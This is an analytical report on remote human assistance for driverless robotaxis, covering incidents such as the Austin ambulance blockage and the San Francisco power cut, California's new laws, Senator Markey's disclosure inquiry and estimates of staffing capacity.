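Police officers can scan a QR code on the side of a Waymo to contact the company's specialists. Waymo also gives cities, including San Antonio, a hotline and a guide to disabling the car, according to Futurism's *Police Officer Helplessly Waves Arms at Waymo That Careened Wrong Way*. Waymo's most experienced remote agents work on its US-based Event Response Team, which deals with the police, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*. When police stop a car, staff can speak to the officer through the car's speakers.

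| How the session starts | Who answers | What that person can do | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo rider presses Support | support staff | send the car to its depot, call a specialist or send a roadside crew | not published |
| Tesla rider requests help | remote operator | advise the car or, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | not published |
| Zoox rider presses the emergency button | support representative | contact first responders; power over the car not disclosed | not published |
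| Officer scans the code on a Waymo | Waymo specialists | help the officer get in and drive | about 30 seconds to get in, in one case |
| Official calls the emergency line in California | remote operator | stop the car, move it or let the official move it | 30 seconds at most, by law |
| Anyone calls 911 | public dispatcher | send a crew or contact the company | varies |

Passengers in California have a weaker right to an answer than officials do. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a driverless passenger vehicle must allow two-way communication with passengers if a failure endangers them or stops the vehicle from working as intended. The rule sets no time limit for this.

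### What a call reveals about the car

A company can compare the time of a person's call with the time of the car's first request to tell whether the car failed to detect a problem or remote help failed to solve it in time. Suppose a passer-by phones three minutes after a car stops across a lane. If the car sent a request after 15 seconds, it detected the problem, but help was slow or didn't work. If it had sent nothing by the time of the call, it had failed to detect that it was stuck, and answering requests faster would not fix that.

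An earlier request for help makes no difference if nobody is willing and authorized to act on it. In early 2026, a Miami rider reported being trapped for 45 minutes on a causeway on-ramp. The Waymo had reached the edge of its service area and stopped at an angle, blocking the lane. The highway patrol and a Waymo technician both declined to move it, and a tow truck finally took it away, according to Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*.

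### The Austin shooting

In March 2026, Axios reported on a Waymo that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The car was picking up a passenger near the scene. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road in front of the ambulance. In a bystander's video, a woman pleads with the car to go and a man suggests getting into it.

A police officer arrives about 30 seconds into the video and scans the code with his phone. About 30 seconds later, he gets into the front seat. While in contact with Waymo, he then takes nearly a minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and police said the incident had no serious consequences.

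It is not publicly known whether the car had already requested help. Axios describes the car as "stuck thinking", trying to do two things at once. If it stood still, even the longest example timer in Google's patent, 18 seconds, would have run out before the officer arrived. If it kept edging back and forth, its software may have counted each movement as progress.

Waymo would have a problem to fix whether or not the car requested help. If the car sent no request, it failed to detect that it was blocking an ambulance. If it sent one promptly, remote staff had at least half a minute before the officer arrived but did not get the car moving, although Waymo says its agents answer within seconds on average.

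Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports told Axios that blocking an ambulance was unacceptable and that a system unable to handle sirens in a crisis should be off the road. A spokesperson for the local emergency medical service said its crews are trained to deal with stopped driverless vehicles. That training is useful, and the officer in the video acted quickly, but the ambulance avoided a longer delay only because its driver could look for another route. On a narrower street or a bridge, the ambulance might have had to wait for the officer.

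### Fifty minutes behind two Waymos

Emily Offenkrantz was stuck at a traffic light in California for about 50 minutes and posted her video on May 20, 2026. According to *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, she was behind two Waymos and sat through ten green lights before calling 911. World Journal's *兩輛Waymo失控 女駕駛受阻1小時*, relaying the California Post, reports instead that the Waymos suddenly changed lanes and trapped her between them.

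The length of the wait is also uncertain. Ten green lights in 50 minutes is one every five minutes, and most traffic lights turn green much more often. She may have counted only some of the green lights, or the wait may have been shorter than she thought, though even 20 minutes would have been far too long.

When Offenkrantz called 911, she learned that someone had already reported the cars. One of the Waymos then suddenly reversed, which frightened her, but it did not hit her car. Another driver guided her out.

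Neither account shows whether the cars had requested help. If their software misread the light as red, it may never have classified them as stuck. The cars could also have requested help immediately and received answers that didn't work. The reversal doesn't show this either, because the car could have been following a path suggested by an agent or one its own software had found.

Her experience also shows that 911 is an indirect way to reach a robotaxi company. The dispatcher already knew about the cars, but it is unclear whether anyone had told Waymo. Since July 1, 2026, a California dispatcher has been able to call a robotaxi company's emergency line and reach a person within 30 seconds. A bystander can now get help through 911 if the dispatcher knows about the line and treats a blocked road as an emergency.

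### Riders who fall asleep

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles in 2025. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip ended.

The car had finished driving, so the request was about the passenger. The Los Angeles Times doesn't report what prompted the assistant to call in. The car may have sent an alert when nobody got out, or a staff member may have noticed. It is also unclear how much of the hour passed before the assistant first spoke to Kasendar, and an hour would have been far too long if he had been in cardiac arrest.

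A car can start a remote assistance session itself. In December 2025, a woman gave birth in a Waymo on the way to the hospital in San Francisco. The vehicle had detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant then called to check on her and contacted 911.

Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there. Roger Patterson, a commander with the local emergency medical service, said about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. Officials in Austin said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, though San Francisco released no figures.

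Assistants can be right to call even at a 3% rate, because sending a crew makes sense if missing an emergency is more than about 33 times as bad as a needless visit, which it clearly is when the rider might die. But the company decides whether to call, while the city pays for the visit. Bryant Walker Smith told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the company loses much of its incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility.

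Companies could reduce these calls without leaving anyone in danger. Austin's dispatchers treat a sleeping rider as a possible heart attack if the assistant can't tell whether the person is breathing, so a better camera view or a breathing sensor could allow a smaller response. Robotaxi companies already pay gig workers to close doors that riders leave open, and these workers could also knock on the window when a sleeping rider is visibly breathing. An ambulance should still go to any rider who might not be breathing.

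David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argues that a robotaxi can be safer than a taxi in an emergency because a human driver may not know how to respond. That may be true for a birth or a seizure, but a taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger awake in seconds, which a voice from a speaker can't do.

### What companies owe first responders

San Francisco's firefighters complained about robotaxis well before the Austin shooting. In 2023, the city's fire department told state regulators that Cruise and Waymo cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked fire engines. That January, firefighters broke the window of a Cruise car to keep it away from their hoses. Jeanine Nicholson, then the fire chief, said her crews should not have to look after the companies' cars.

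California's Assembly Bill 1777 addresses several of these complaints. LegiScan's *Bill Text*, an amended version of the bill, already contained the deadline of July 1, 2026. The resulting law is section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces. It requires a company running driverless vehicles to do the following:

- Staff a dedicated emergency phone line whenever a vehicle is on a public road, and answer calls within 30 seconds.
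- Fit each vehicle with a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach a remote human within 30 seconds.
- Give that human the ability to immobilize the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- Give police and firefighters access to any override system in the vehicle, and train them to use it.
- Tell the fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message, which is an official's order identifying the area.

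The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction. The law sets no deadline for the vehicles to leave, so a car stuck sideways might receive the order at once and still be there ten minutes later. The 30-second limits have the same weakness because they cover only the wait for a human. If the Austin incident had happened in California after July 1, Waymo could have met every time limit in the law while its car blocked the ambulance.

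How much control the remote person must have depends on whether the "or" in the law means any one of the three abilities or all of them. If one is enough, Waymo can comply by letting an officer drive the car. If all three are required, the company must also be able to make the car move as an official directs. Waymo's agents normally suggest a path that the ADS may reject, as happened to the rider stranded in Atlanta, and a suggestion is not enough when an official directs a car out of the way. The question matters most for Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel for an officer to use.

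The California DMV's rules largely repeat the law, but they only require a company to certify that it has staff who can stop the vehicle or get it moved. The law requires the person who answers the call to have that ability. A company that read only the DMV's rules might let a call handler answer and then transfer the officer, which could waste valuable seconds. Trucks of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the voice-device and override requirements, but the requirements for the phone line and for orders to leave an area still apply.

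Companies must also give first responders a plan for dealing with their vehicles. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the plan to explain how to immobilize a car, check whether anyone is inside and get it off the road, with or without remote staff. The company must review the plan at least once a year and update it to reflect incidents.

A company that doesn't certify full compliance with the phone, voice and override duties cannot renew its permit or expand where its vehicles drive. The DMV can also restrict or suspend a permit, usually with 30 days' notice but immediately if there is an imminent hazard. Since July 1, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance for an alleged traffic violation. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for priority review.

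The California DMV also requires monthly reports of immobilized vehicles from companies with a driverless testing permit, starting 120 days after the rules take effect. Each report must give how long a vehicle was stopped before a human drove it, what the company had tried, and whether the vehicle was blocking an emergency vehicle. The DMV does not ask when the vehicle first requested help, which would show whether it had failed to detect the problem or was waiting for a response.

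Texas will require licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to the companies about cars that had driven through emergency scenes, ignored flares and cones, and obstructed ambulances. It urged them to fix these problems and said it would arrange meetings to check that they had.

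Rules and hotlines work only if the officer at the scene knows about them. A driver who collided with a Waymo in Georgia said she waited over an hour because the state trooper had never dealt with one and didn't know what to do, according to Daily Dot's *Whole department didn't know what to do*. Her account is the only evidence, but the problem is plausible in a state where few officers have encountered a driverless car. In San Antonio, an officer waved his arms at an occupied Waymo that had entered a drive-through the wrong way. The police said officers then followed Waymo's access procedure and "the vehicle was manually moved", but did not make clear who moved it.

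Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, wants all companies to use one procedure. He told Bloomberg that a firefighter on a four-minute response can't stop to look up which company's car is in the way and how it works. He is probably right that a common method would help more than better manuals. Companies may have good reasons to build different cars, but much less reason to put the emergency controls in different places.

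### Letting bystanders give orders

Bystanders are often at the scene before the police. In Austin, they could see before the officer arrived that the car had to move, but had no way to make it do so. California's law wouldn't have helped them directly, because it gives only emergency response officials the power to direct a vehicle.

The simplest change would be to let anyone instruct a car to stop or back up. This would save time when a bystander can correct the car's mistake. The car could still check for people and obstacles before following the instruction, as it does when a remote agent suggests a path.

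But even an order to stop can be dangerous when a rider is inside, because someone harassing the rider could use it to hold the car in place and put the rider in a much worse position. On its help page, Waymo tells riders who feel threatened to call 911. An order to move has other risks, because a clear path may lead through a fire scene. When bystanders lifted the police tape in front of Serve's robot in Los Angeles, even the remote operator accepted their invitation to go through.

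Pranks are also likely. iDNES.cz's *Taxi bez řidiče přinášejí nové starosti. Spící cestující musí řešit záchranné složky* links to a story about one prankster who led about fifty Waymos into a dead-end street and caused a jam. A public control on every car would invite many more pranks.

A better option is to let bystanders call for help without giving them control. A button on the outside of the car could open a voice line and send the camera view to a remote agent, who would decide what to do. The software could also use button presses as evidence. If two people press the button within a minute, it should lower its confidence that the car is only waiting at a red light.

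Answering these calls would take little staff time even if people abused the system. Suppose each of the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November 2026 recall received one prank call a day and an agent spent 30 seconds on each. The calls would take about 37 hours of work a day, or fewer than two agents on duty around the clock. Bursts of prank calls could still delay genuine ones, so Waymo would need to put emergency officials in a separate queue.

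Officials need stronger powers than the public, so companies must be able to recognise them. Anyone can scan a code on the side of a car, so scanning it doesn't identify someone as an official, but an agent can look for a uniform through the cameras. Orders covering a whole area need a stricter check because one false message could divert many cars. California's law gives companies time to set up this check. After an official gives notice that they want to send such orders, the company has 30 business days to provide the information needed to begin.

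## How often vehicles ask

None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey publishes how often its vehicles request remote assistance. Most of the available figures come from Cruise, which reported them in 2023 and no longer runs robotaxis. People often compare these figures with staffing figures or counts of human interventions, which measure different things.

### Five different quantities

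In a hypothetical fleet, ten robotaxis each drive for ten hours at an average of 10 mph, covering 1,000 miles in total. They send 200 requests. The cars resolve 140 themselves, and one agent answers the other 60, spending a minute on each. In 50 cases the agent confirms the car's plan, and in 10 the answer changes it.

Five quantities describe that day:

- **Requests sent:** one every 5 miles.
- **Requests answered:** one every 17 miles.
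- **Answers that changed the plan:** one every 100 miles.
- **Share of driving time with an agent's help:** 1%.
- **Agents per vehicle:** one for every ten cars.

These cars call for help every 5 miles but drive without help 99% of the time, so a critic could cite the first figure and the company the second, and both would be accurate. The staffing ratio is even less informative about the cars, because the agent was busy for only one hour in ten. Sidewalk robot companies' claims of 99% autonomy are ambiguous in the same way.

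### Cruise's figures from 2023

In November 2023, The New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with the operation, that Cruise's workers intervened to assist its cars every 2.5 to five miles (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2023). Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on Hacker News that this was how often the cars started a remote assistance session, not how often a human helped. A spokesperson then told CNBC that the cars started a session every four to five miles (Slashdot, *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*).

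The two ranges overlap, and both could be right if Cruise gave an average while the newspaper's sources were describing difficult districts or days. Whether the workers "intervened" matters more than the difference between the ranges. A Cruise spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* said that a car often started a session before it was certain to need help, for example when construction blocked its path. Vogt said that the cars resolved many sessions before a human looked at them, and that many others were quick confirmation checks. He didn't say how many, so Cruise never disclosed how often an agent answered or changed a car's plan.

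Vogt also said that Cruise's cars were under remote assistance an average of 2–4% of the time in complex urban environments. At 10 mph, a car takes 24 to 30 minutes to drive four to five miles, so the average session would have lasted about 30 to 70 seconds. Some sessions must have been much longer, since many ended within seconds.

Cruise had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If every session had occupied an assistant from start to finish, the assistants would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time. The true share was probably lower because the cars resolved some sessions themselves. Vogt said the company had overstaffed its small fleet to cope with local bursts of requests.

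The spokesperson's claim that assistants answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds is harder to interpret, because such quick answers would have left the cars very little time to resolve "many" sessions before a human looked. "Answered" may have meant only that an assistant had connected, or the figure may have left out sessions that the cars had already ended.

The New York Times also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Vogt believed that the figure included the people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars, though some readers took it as a measure of remote help. At that ratio, 20 cars would have 30 workers, and keeping one remote assistant on duty around the clock would take only four or five of them.

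Remote assistants were therefore a small part of the cost. At $18 an hour, which was probably less than Cruise could get away with paying, according to DSHR's Blog, an assistant shared by 15 to 20 cars costs $0.90 to $1.20 per car per hour. This helps explain Vogt's remark that Cruise had little to gain from reducing the 2–4% much further. A company may leave its request rate where it is, even if its engineers could reduce it, because they have more valuable work to do.

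Cruise gave these figures weeks after it lost its California permits in a dispute over what it had disclosed about a crash, so it had a motive to reassure people and a damaged reputation for candour. The figures are still credible as Cruise's averages for 2023, because a company trying to reassure people would be unlikely to invent a rate as unflattering as one session every four to five miles. They don't show how often Waymo or Zoox vehicles request help today.

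### What the companies told Markey

Markey asked the seven companies for the number of remote assistance sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. None of them provided either figure.

The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request help. Aurora said that the frequency "varies" and that it was confident in its procedures. May Mobility said that its rate changed constantly and that the industry had no standard way to measure it, so the numbers could mislead. Nuro said that publishing details could create security vulnerabilities or reveal proprietary information. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. Tesla skipped the question, and Zoox described how its staff help without saying how often.

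Waymo told Markey in its letter that improvements to the automated driving system have "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it did not say by how much or since when. The claim is plausible, but other changes could also lower the rate. Freeway trips add many miles with few junctions, so a fleet that starts using freeways will probably send fewer requests per mile even with the same software. Engineers can also lower the rate by setting the cars to request help less readily.

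Waymo also says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers, but in the same paragraph it says a "significant portion" of requests end without advice from an agent. If Waymo chose both phrases carefully, agents answer some requests after the car has resolved them. Even a count of answered requests would overstate how often the cars needed an answer.

Motional was the only company to give numbers. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles. By March 2026, the share had fallen to about 6%. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles.

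These percentages are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether Motional's cars now request help less often. Suppose the cars made 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. If the other 10 stayed constant, a fall in the obstacle share to 6% would mean the total had dropped to fewer than 11. But the total could have stayed at 100, with 6 requests about obstacles and 94 about other things. This might happen if Motional had moved its cars to busier places, such as hotel pickup areas. The figures are good evidence that the mix of problems changed, but only weak evidence that the rate of requests fell.

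The table compares Cruise's 2023 disclosures with Waymo's from February 2026.

| Quantity | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | one per 4–5 miles | falling per mile, no figure |
| Requests answered | no figure | no figure |
| Answers that changed the plan | no figure | no figure |
| Share of time with help | 2–4% | no figure |
| Vehicles per agent on duty | 15–20 | about 43 |

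### What Waymo's staffing can show

Waymo's 43 vehicles per agent is not directly comparable with Cruise's 15 to 20, because Waymo's figure includes its whole fleet, while Cruise's seems to have covered only the driverless cars in operation.

Waymo also said in February 2026 that its cars drove over four million miles a week, which allows a fairer comparison with Cruise. At an assumed average of 15 mph, including stops, that is about 267,000 hours of driving a week, so roughly 1,600 of the 3,000 cars would be moving at any moment. Each of the 70 agents would then serve about 23 moving cars. At 20 mph the ratio would be 17, within Cruise's range, and at 10 mph it would be 34. Waymo may well need fewer agents per moving car than Cruise did, but its published figures aren't enough to establish this.

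The same figures limit how much human help the cars can be getting. With 70 agents on duty at all times, Waymo has 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week. Even if the agents never paused, and each attended to one car at a time, they could cover only about 4.4% of those 267,000 driving hours. Waymo therefore has far too few agents in the Philippines and Michigan for them to be secretly steering the cars for most of their trips.

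Staffing says much less about how often the agents answer. Let M be the miles driven in a week, t the number of seconds an agent spends on each answer, A the number of agents on duty and u the share of their time spent answering. A week has 604,800 seconds, so

miles per answered request = Mt / (604,800 × Au)

The table shows what the agents could handle if they were busy half the time (u = 0.5), based on 4 million miles and 400,000 rides a week. The miles include those the cars drive without a passenger.

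| Agent's time per answer | Answers per week | Miles per answer | Answers per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.1 million | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 30 seconds | 706,000 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 minutes | 71,000 | 57 | 0.18 |

These figures are limits on capacity, not estimates of how often vehicles ask. If the agents spent a tenth of their time answering, a car could get a 30-second answer every 28 miles instead of every 5.7. A company has good reason to keep its agents idle for much of the day, because a car that asks when they are all busy has to wait.

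Cars could send many more requests than agents answer. If the cars settled four out of five requests without taking any of an agent's time, and agents took 30 seconds to answer each of the others, the cars could send a request every 1.1 miles. The same 70 people could therefore be enough whether cars send a request nearly every mile or every 50 miles.

Agents also do some work that has little to do with driving. A ten-second check after every ride that the car is empty and clean would take about 1,100 agent-hours a week, or 9% of the total. The 70 agents also include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on one collision.

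The calculation applies only to February 2026. Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, and the company has not published a newer count of agents. News reports can also make the ratio sound as if agents supervise the cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the 70 agents as "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis", although Waymo says the agents wait for requests and don't monitor the cars.

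### Does frequent help mean low autonomy?

In its report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that if remote staff frequently help the cars, then the cars still rely heavily on people, which undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. It adds that lawmakers need the rates to understand the safety risks. The full argument has four steps:

1. If cars send many requests, humans often help them.
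2. If humans often help a car, it could not have managed alone.
3. If a car cannot manage alone, it has little autonomy.
4. If a car has little autonomy, it is less safe.

The number of requests doesn't measure how often cars receive help if they resolve most requests themselves, as Waymo says its cars do. A count of answered requests would measure this, but no company has published one.

A car that receives help doesn't necessarily need it, because sometimes it only asks a person to confirm its plan. Companies say that many requests are precautions, but outsiders can't tell how many because the companies don't disclose what share of answers change the car's plan.

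SAE International's levels of driving automation set no maximum number of requests for help, so a robotaxi that asked for advice every mile could still be Level 4. In ordinary speech, though, people would hardly call such a car autonomous, and an investor would want to know how many people it takes to keep it moving.

A car that pulls over safely when its connection fails depends on people to finish its trips but not to avoid a crash. Several companies told Markey that their vehicles are designed to do this. Markey's office objects that this assumes a car can get off the road without guidance. The objection is reasonable, since the car may have asked for help precisely because it misunderstood the scene. Records of what the cars did when the connection dropped or nobody answered would settle this, but a request rate would not.

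The last step in the argument, from low autonomy to danger, is the weakest, because frequent calls for help are mainly a problem of cost, as Philip Koopman argued. Markey (2026) partly agrees. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, he wrote that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important redundancy.

A low request rate can even be a bad sign. Suppose a company raises its threshold for requesting help, and its cars send half as many requests. This does little harm if the software is as good as the company thinks, but if the software is overconfident, the cars will make some mistakes that remote staff had no chance to prevent. A ranking by request rate would score both cases the same, and might lead other companies to make their cars ask less often.

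Markey also asked how often human input changed the plan, which would be a better measure of the software than the request rate. In the invented fleet, 50 of the 60 answers only confirmed the car's plan. If agents had changed 50 plans instead, the request rate would be the same, but the software would look much worse. The measure isn't perfect, because an agent may replace a safe plan with a quicker one. Companies would also have to say whether they count an answer that supplies a missing fact, such as which lane is closed, as a change.

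### The case for publishing the figures

The number of answers matters for safety because each one may be wrong, so Markey can justify disclosure without the claim about autonomy. If Waymo's agents got 0.5% of their answers wrong, 706,000 answers a week would include about 3,500 wrong ones, and 71,000 would include about 350. Many would be harmless, such as a mistake about litter on a seat, and the car might reject others. But the Austin school bus case shows that cars sometimes act on wrong answers, and nobody outside Waymo knows whether that happens once in thousands of answers or once in millions.

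The case for disclosure is strongest for Tesla, whose staff may drive its cars remotely. Markey's office calls Tesla's silence especially concerning for this reason and because of the company's history of overstating what its software can do. If Tesla published the number of remote takeovers, safety researchers could calculate how often takeovers end in a collision.

The best argument against publishing the numbers is May Mobility's, that they aren't comparable. One company may count a request that its car cancels after half a second, while another may count only requests that reach an agent's screen. A regulator could largely solve this by defining what counts as a request, an answer and a changed plan. Differences in roads would still affect the results, as they do with crash rates, so the figures would have to be broken down by city and road type.

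Waymo's argument that the figures are irrelevant is less convincing. It told Markey that the "raw number" of requests is not material to understanding its system's performance. This is fair for a total, which grows with the fleet, but Markey had asked for a rate per mile or per trip. Waymo itself attributes its falling rate per mile to better software, which would make the rate relevant to the system's performance.

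The trade-secret argument is stronger, because a detailed breakdown by city and scene type would show competitors where Waymo's software performs poorly. A single national figure for each quantity would reveal much less. Waymo also lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among its secrets, although the same letter gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet. Waymo may mean the ratios for particular cities or shifts.

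Companies could keep these figures secret from competitors and still give them to regulators. Waymo objected to putting the figures in a letter that might be published "without legal assurance of proper protections", and Aurora offered Markey's office a briefing that would protect its proprietary information. A law could require the companies to give detailed figures to NHTSA in confidence and let the agency publish totals. This would also make Nuro's security concern easier to address, since an attacker could learn little from an annual average.

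### What regulators collect

California changed its reporting rules on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, vehicle immobilisations, hard braking and miles travelled among the data companies must report. The agency no longer requires disengagement reports, which counted how many times a company had to switch off a test vehicle's self-driving mode because of a failure or for safety.

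The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, does not include requests for remote assistance among the new measures it describes. The closest is an immobilisation, in which a driverless vehicle has stopped in an active traffic lane, cannot continue driving, and needs somebody to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely.

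A stopped car counts as immobilised if a remote driver moves it, but not if it gets moving again on an agent's advice, however long it blocked the lane. Companies that use remote driving may therefore report more immobilisations than companies that only suggest paths, even if their cars get stuck equally often.

The reports will include what the company tried first, so the DMV can combine them with the mileage figures to calculate how many times per million miles remote advice failed to get a car moving, but not how many times it succeeded.

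Federal rules are further from measuring remote assistance. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes, so it doesn't cover requests that end without one. Zoox is a partial exception. It told Markey that its federal exemption permits remote guidance and comes with reporting requirements, but it didn't say what it reports. A 2026 draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill to regulate automated vehicles nationally, would replace the standing order with a national data repository. According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, companies would have to report certain crashes and their total miles in commercial service.

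Markey promised a bill of his own on March 31, 2026. It would set standards for where remote staff may work, their qualifications and transmission delay, and would include "robust reporting requirements" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The press release doesn't specify whether companies would have to report request rates. There is no public sign so far that he has introduced the bill, or that NHTSA has opened the broad investigation of remote assistance he requested the same day. The agency's known inquiries concern particular failures, such as the collision in Santa Monica.

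Two related bills would not fill the gap. Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January, which would require reports of miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and certain injuries, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill to stop driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

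California came close to regulating the staffing ratio directly. State senator Dave Cortese's bill SB 1246 at one stage required one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles. An amendment described by the California Legislature relaxed this to one for every five. For Waymo's whole fleet in February 2026, the first ratio would have required 1,000 people on duty and the second 600, instead of 70.

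Senator Dave Cortese wanted to end the practice of "one person monitoring dozens of vehicles", according to his office's *No Driver, No Oversight?*. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called the proposed ratio of staff to vehicles arbitrary and objected to treating assistants like remote drivers, because their tasks are very different. The objection is sound for staff who only answer requests. Cruise's cars were under assistance 2–4% of the time, and at that rate an agent serving five cars would be busy for at most 10–20% of a shift. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer would protect the public more directly and let each company work out how many people it needs.

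The governor signed SB 1246, and it became law on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). The ratio changed as the bill moved through the legislature, so neither one to three nor one to five should be assumed to be the current rule. The version sent to the governor added reporting on how quickly companies respond to incidents, according to Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Response times would show how well a company handles incidents, but not how often its cars request help in ordinary driving.

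## When many vehicles ask at once

Waymo's 70 agents may be enough on an ordinary day but far too few when hundreds of its cars have the same problem at once. If a car must check with a human before crossing a junction with dead traffic lights, a single failed set of lights delays it by a few seconds. But when a power cut darkens a third of a city, every car there has to check at about the same time.

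Requests with unrelated causes are easier to staff for because they tend to even out. Suppose 800 cars each send a request every 20 minutes on average, independently of one another. Agents would get about 40 requests a minute, and chance would push the number above 60 in fewer than two minutes a day. A shared cause, such as a power cut or a flood, could push the rate to 200 a minute and keep it there for an hour.

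### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local utility, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In its filing to the CPUC, Waymo said 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The timeline is based on that filing, PG&E's times as reported by Smart Cities Dive (2025), and city records from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

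| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main power cut begins; two hours later about 130,000 customers are without electricity |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
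| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problem cars |

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later. The trouble came from the cars that stopped to ask an agent for confirmation before crossing.

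Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors in March 2026 that the cars had handled the early stages but sent more of these checks as the evening went on, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo has not fully explained why the number of checks jumped at about 5 p.m. The sun set a few minutes before five, so nightfall may have made unlit junctions harder for the software to assess.

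The city's records suggest the trouble began earlier. One car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20, and dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at about 3. A few stuck cars were an early warning, but they don't contradict Waymo's claim that its fleet had no "notable issues" at dark signals in the first hours.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting them to its current scale. This is plausible, because the number of agents needed grows with the fleet. If each car asked once every ten minutes and each answer took 30 seconds, 50 cars would keep two or three agents busy, while 829 would need about 41. But it also means Waymo didn't change a rule made for a small fleet until it failed in a large one. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management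 failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

Riders and officials had trouble getting through too. One stranded rider gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked, according to Fortune (2025). City dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to the hotline, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie sent Waymo the first of five texts about blocked streets, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

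The hotline had already failed on June 8, 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called five times that day without getting effective help, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. These involved 829 cars, which stopped about twice each on average. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

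Waymo said the figure included stops for ordinary traffic and other drivers' erratic behaviour, so it isn't a count of unanswered requests either. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made fewer than one stop for every four signals they crossed.

In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two others. The city found at least four incidents in which first responders had moved cars. The city's figure is probably more accurate because it comes from the responders' own records, though the city says those records are incomplete.

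The CPUC's judge also asked how long the stops had lasted, but Waymo's filing gave no durations. The company again declined to provide them at the March hearing, according to SFCTA. If each stop lasted two minutes, the total would be at least 53 hours, but it could be several times that. Waymo had at first withheld even the number of stops, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and released it three weeks later.

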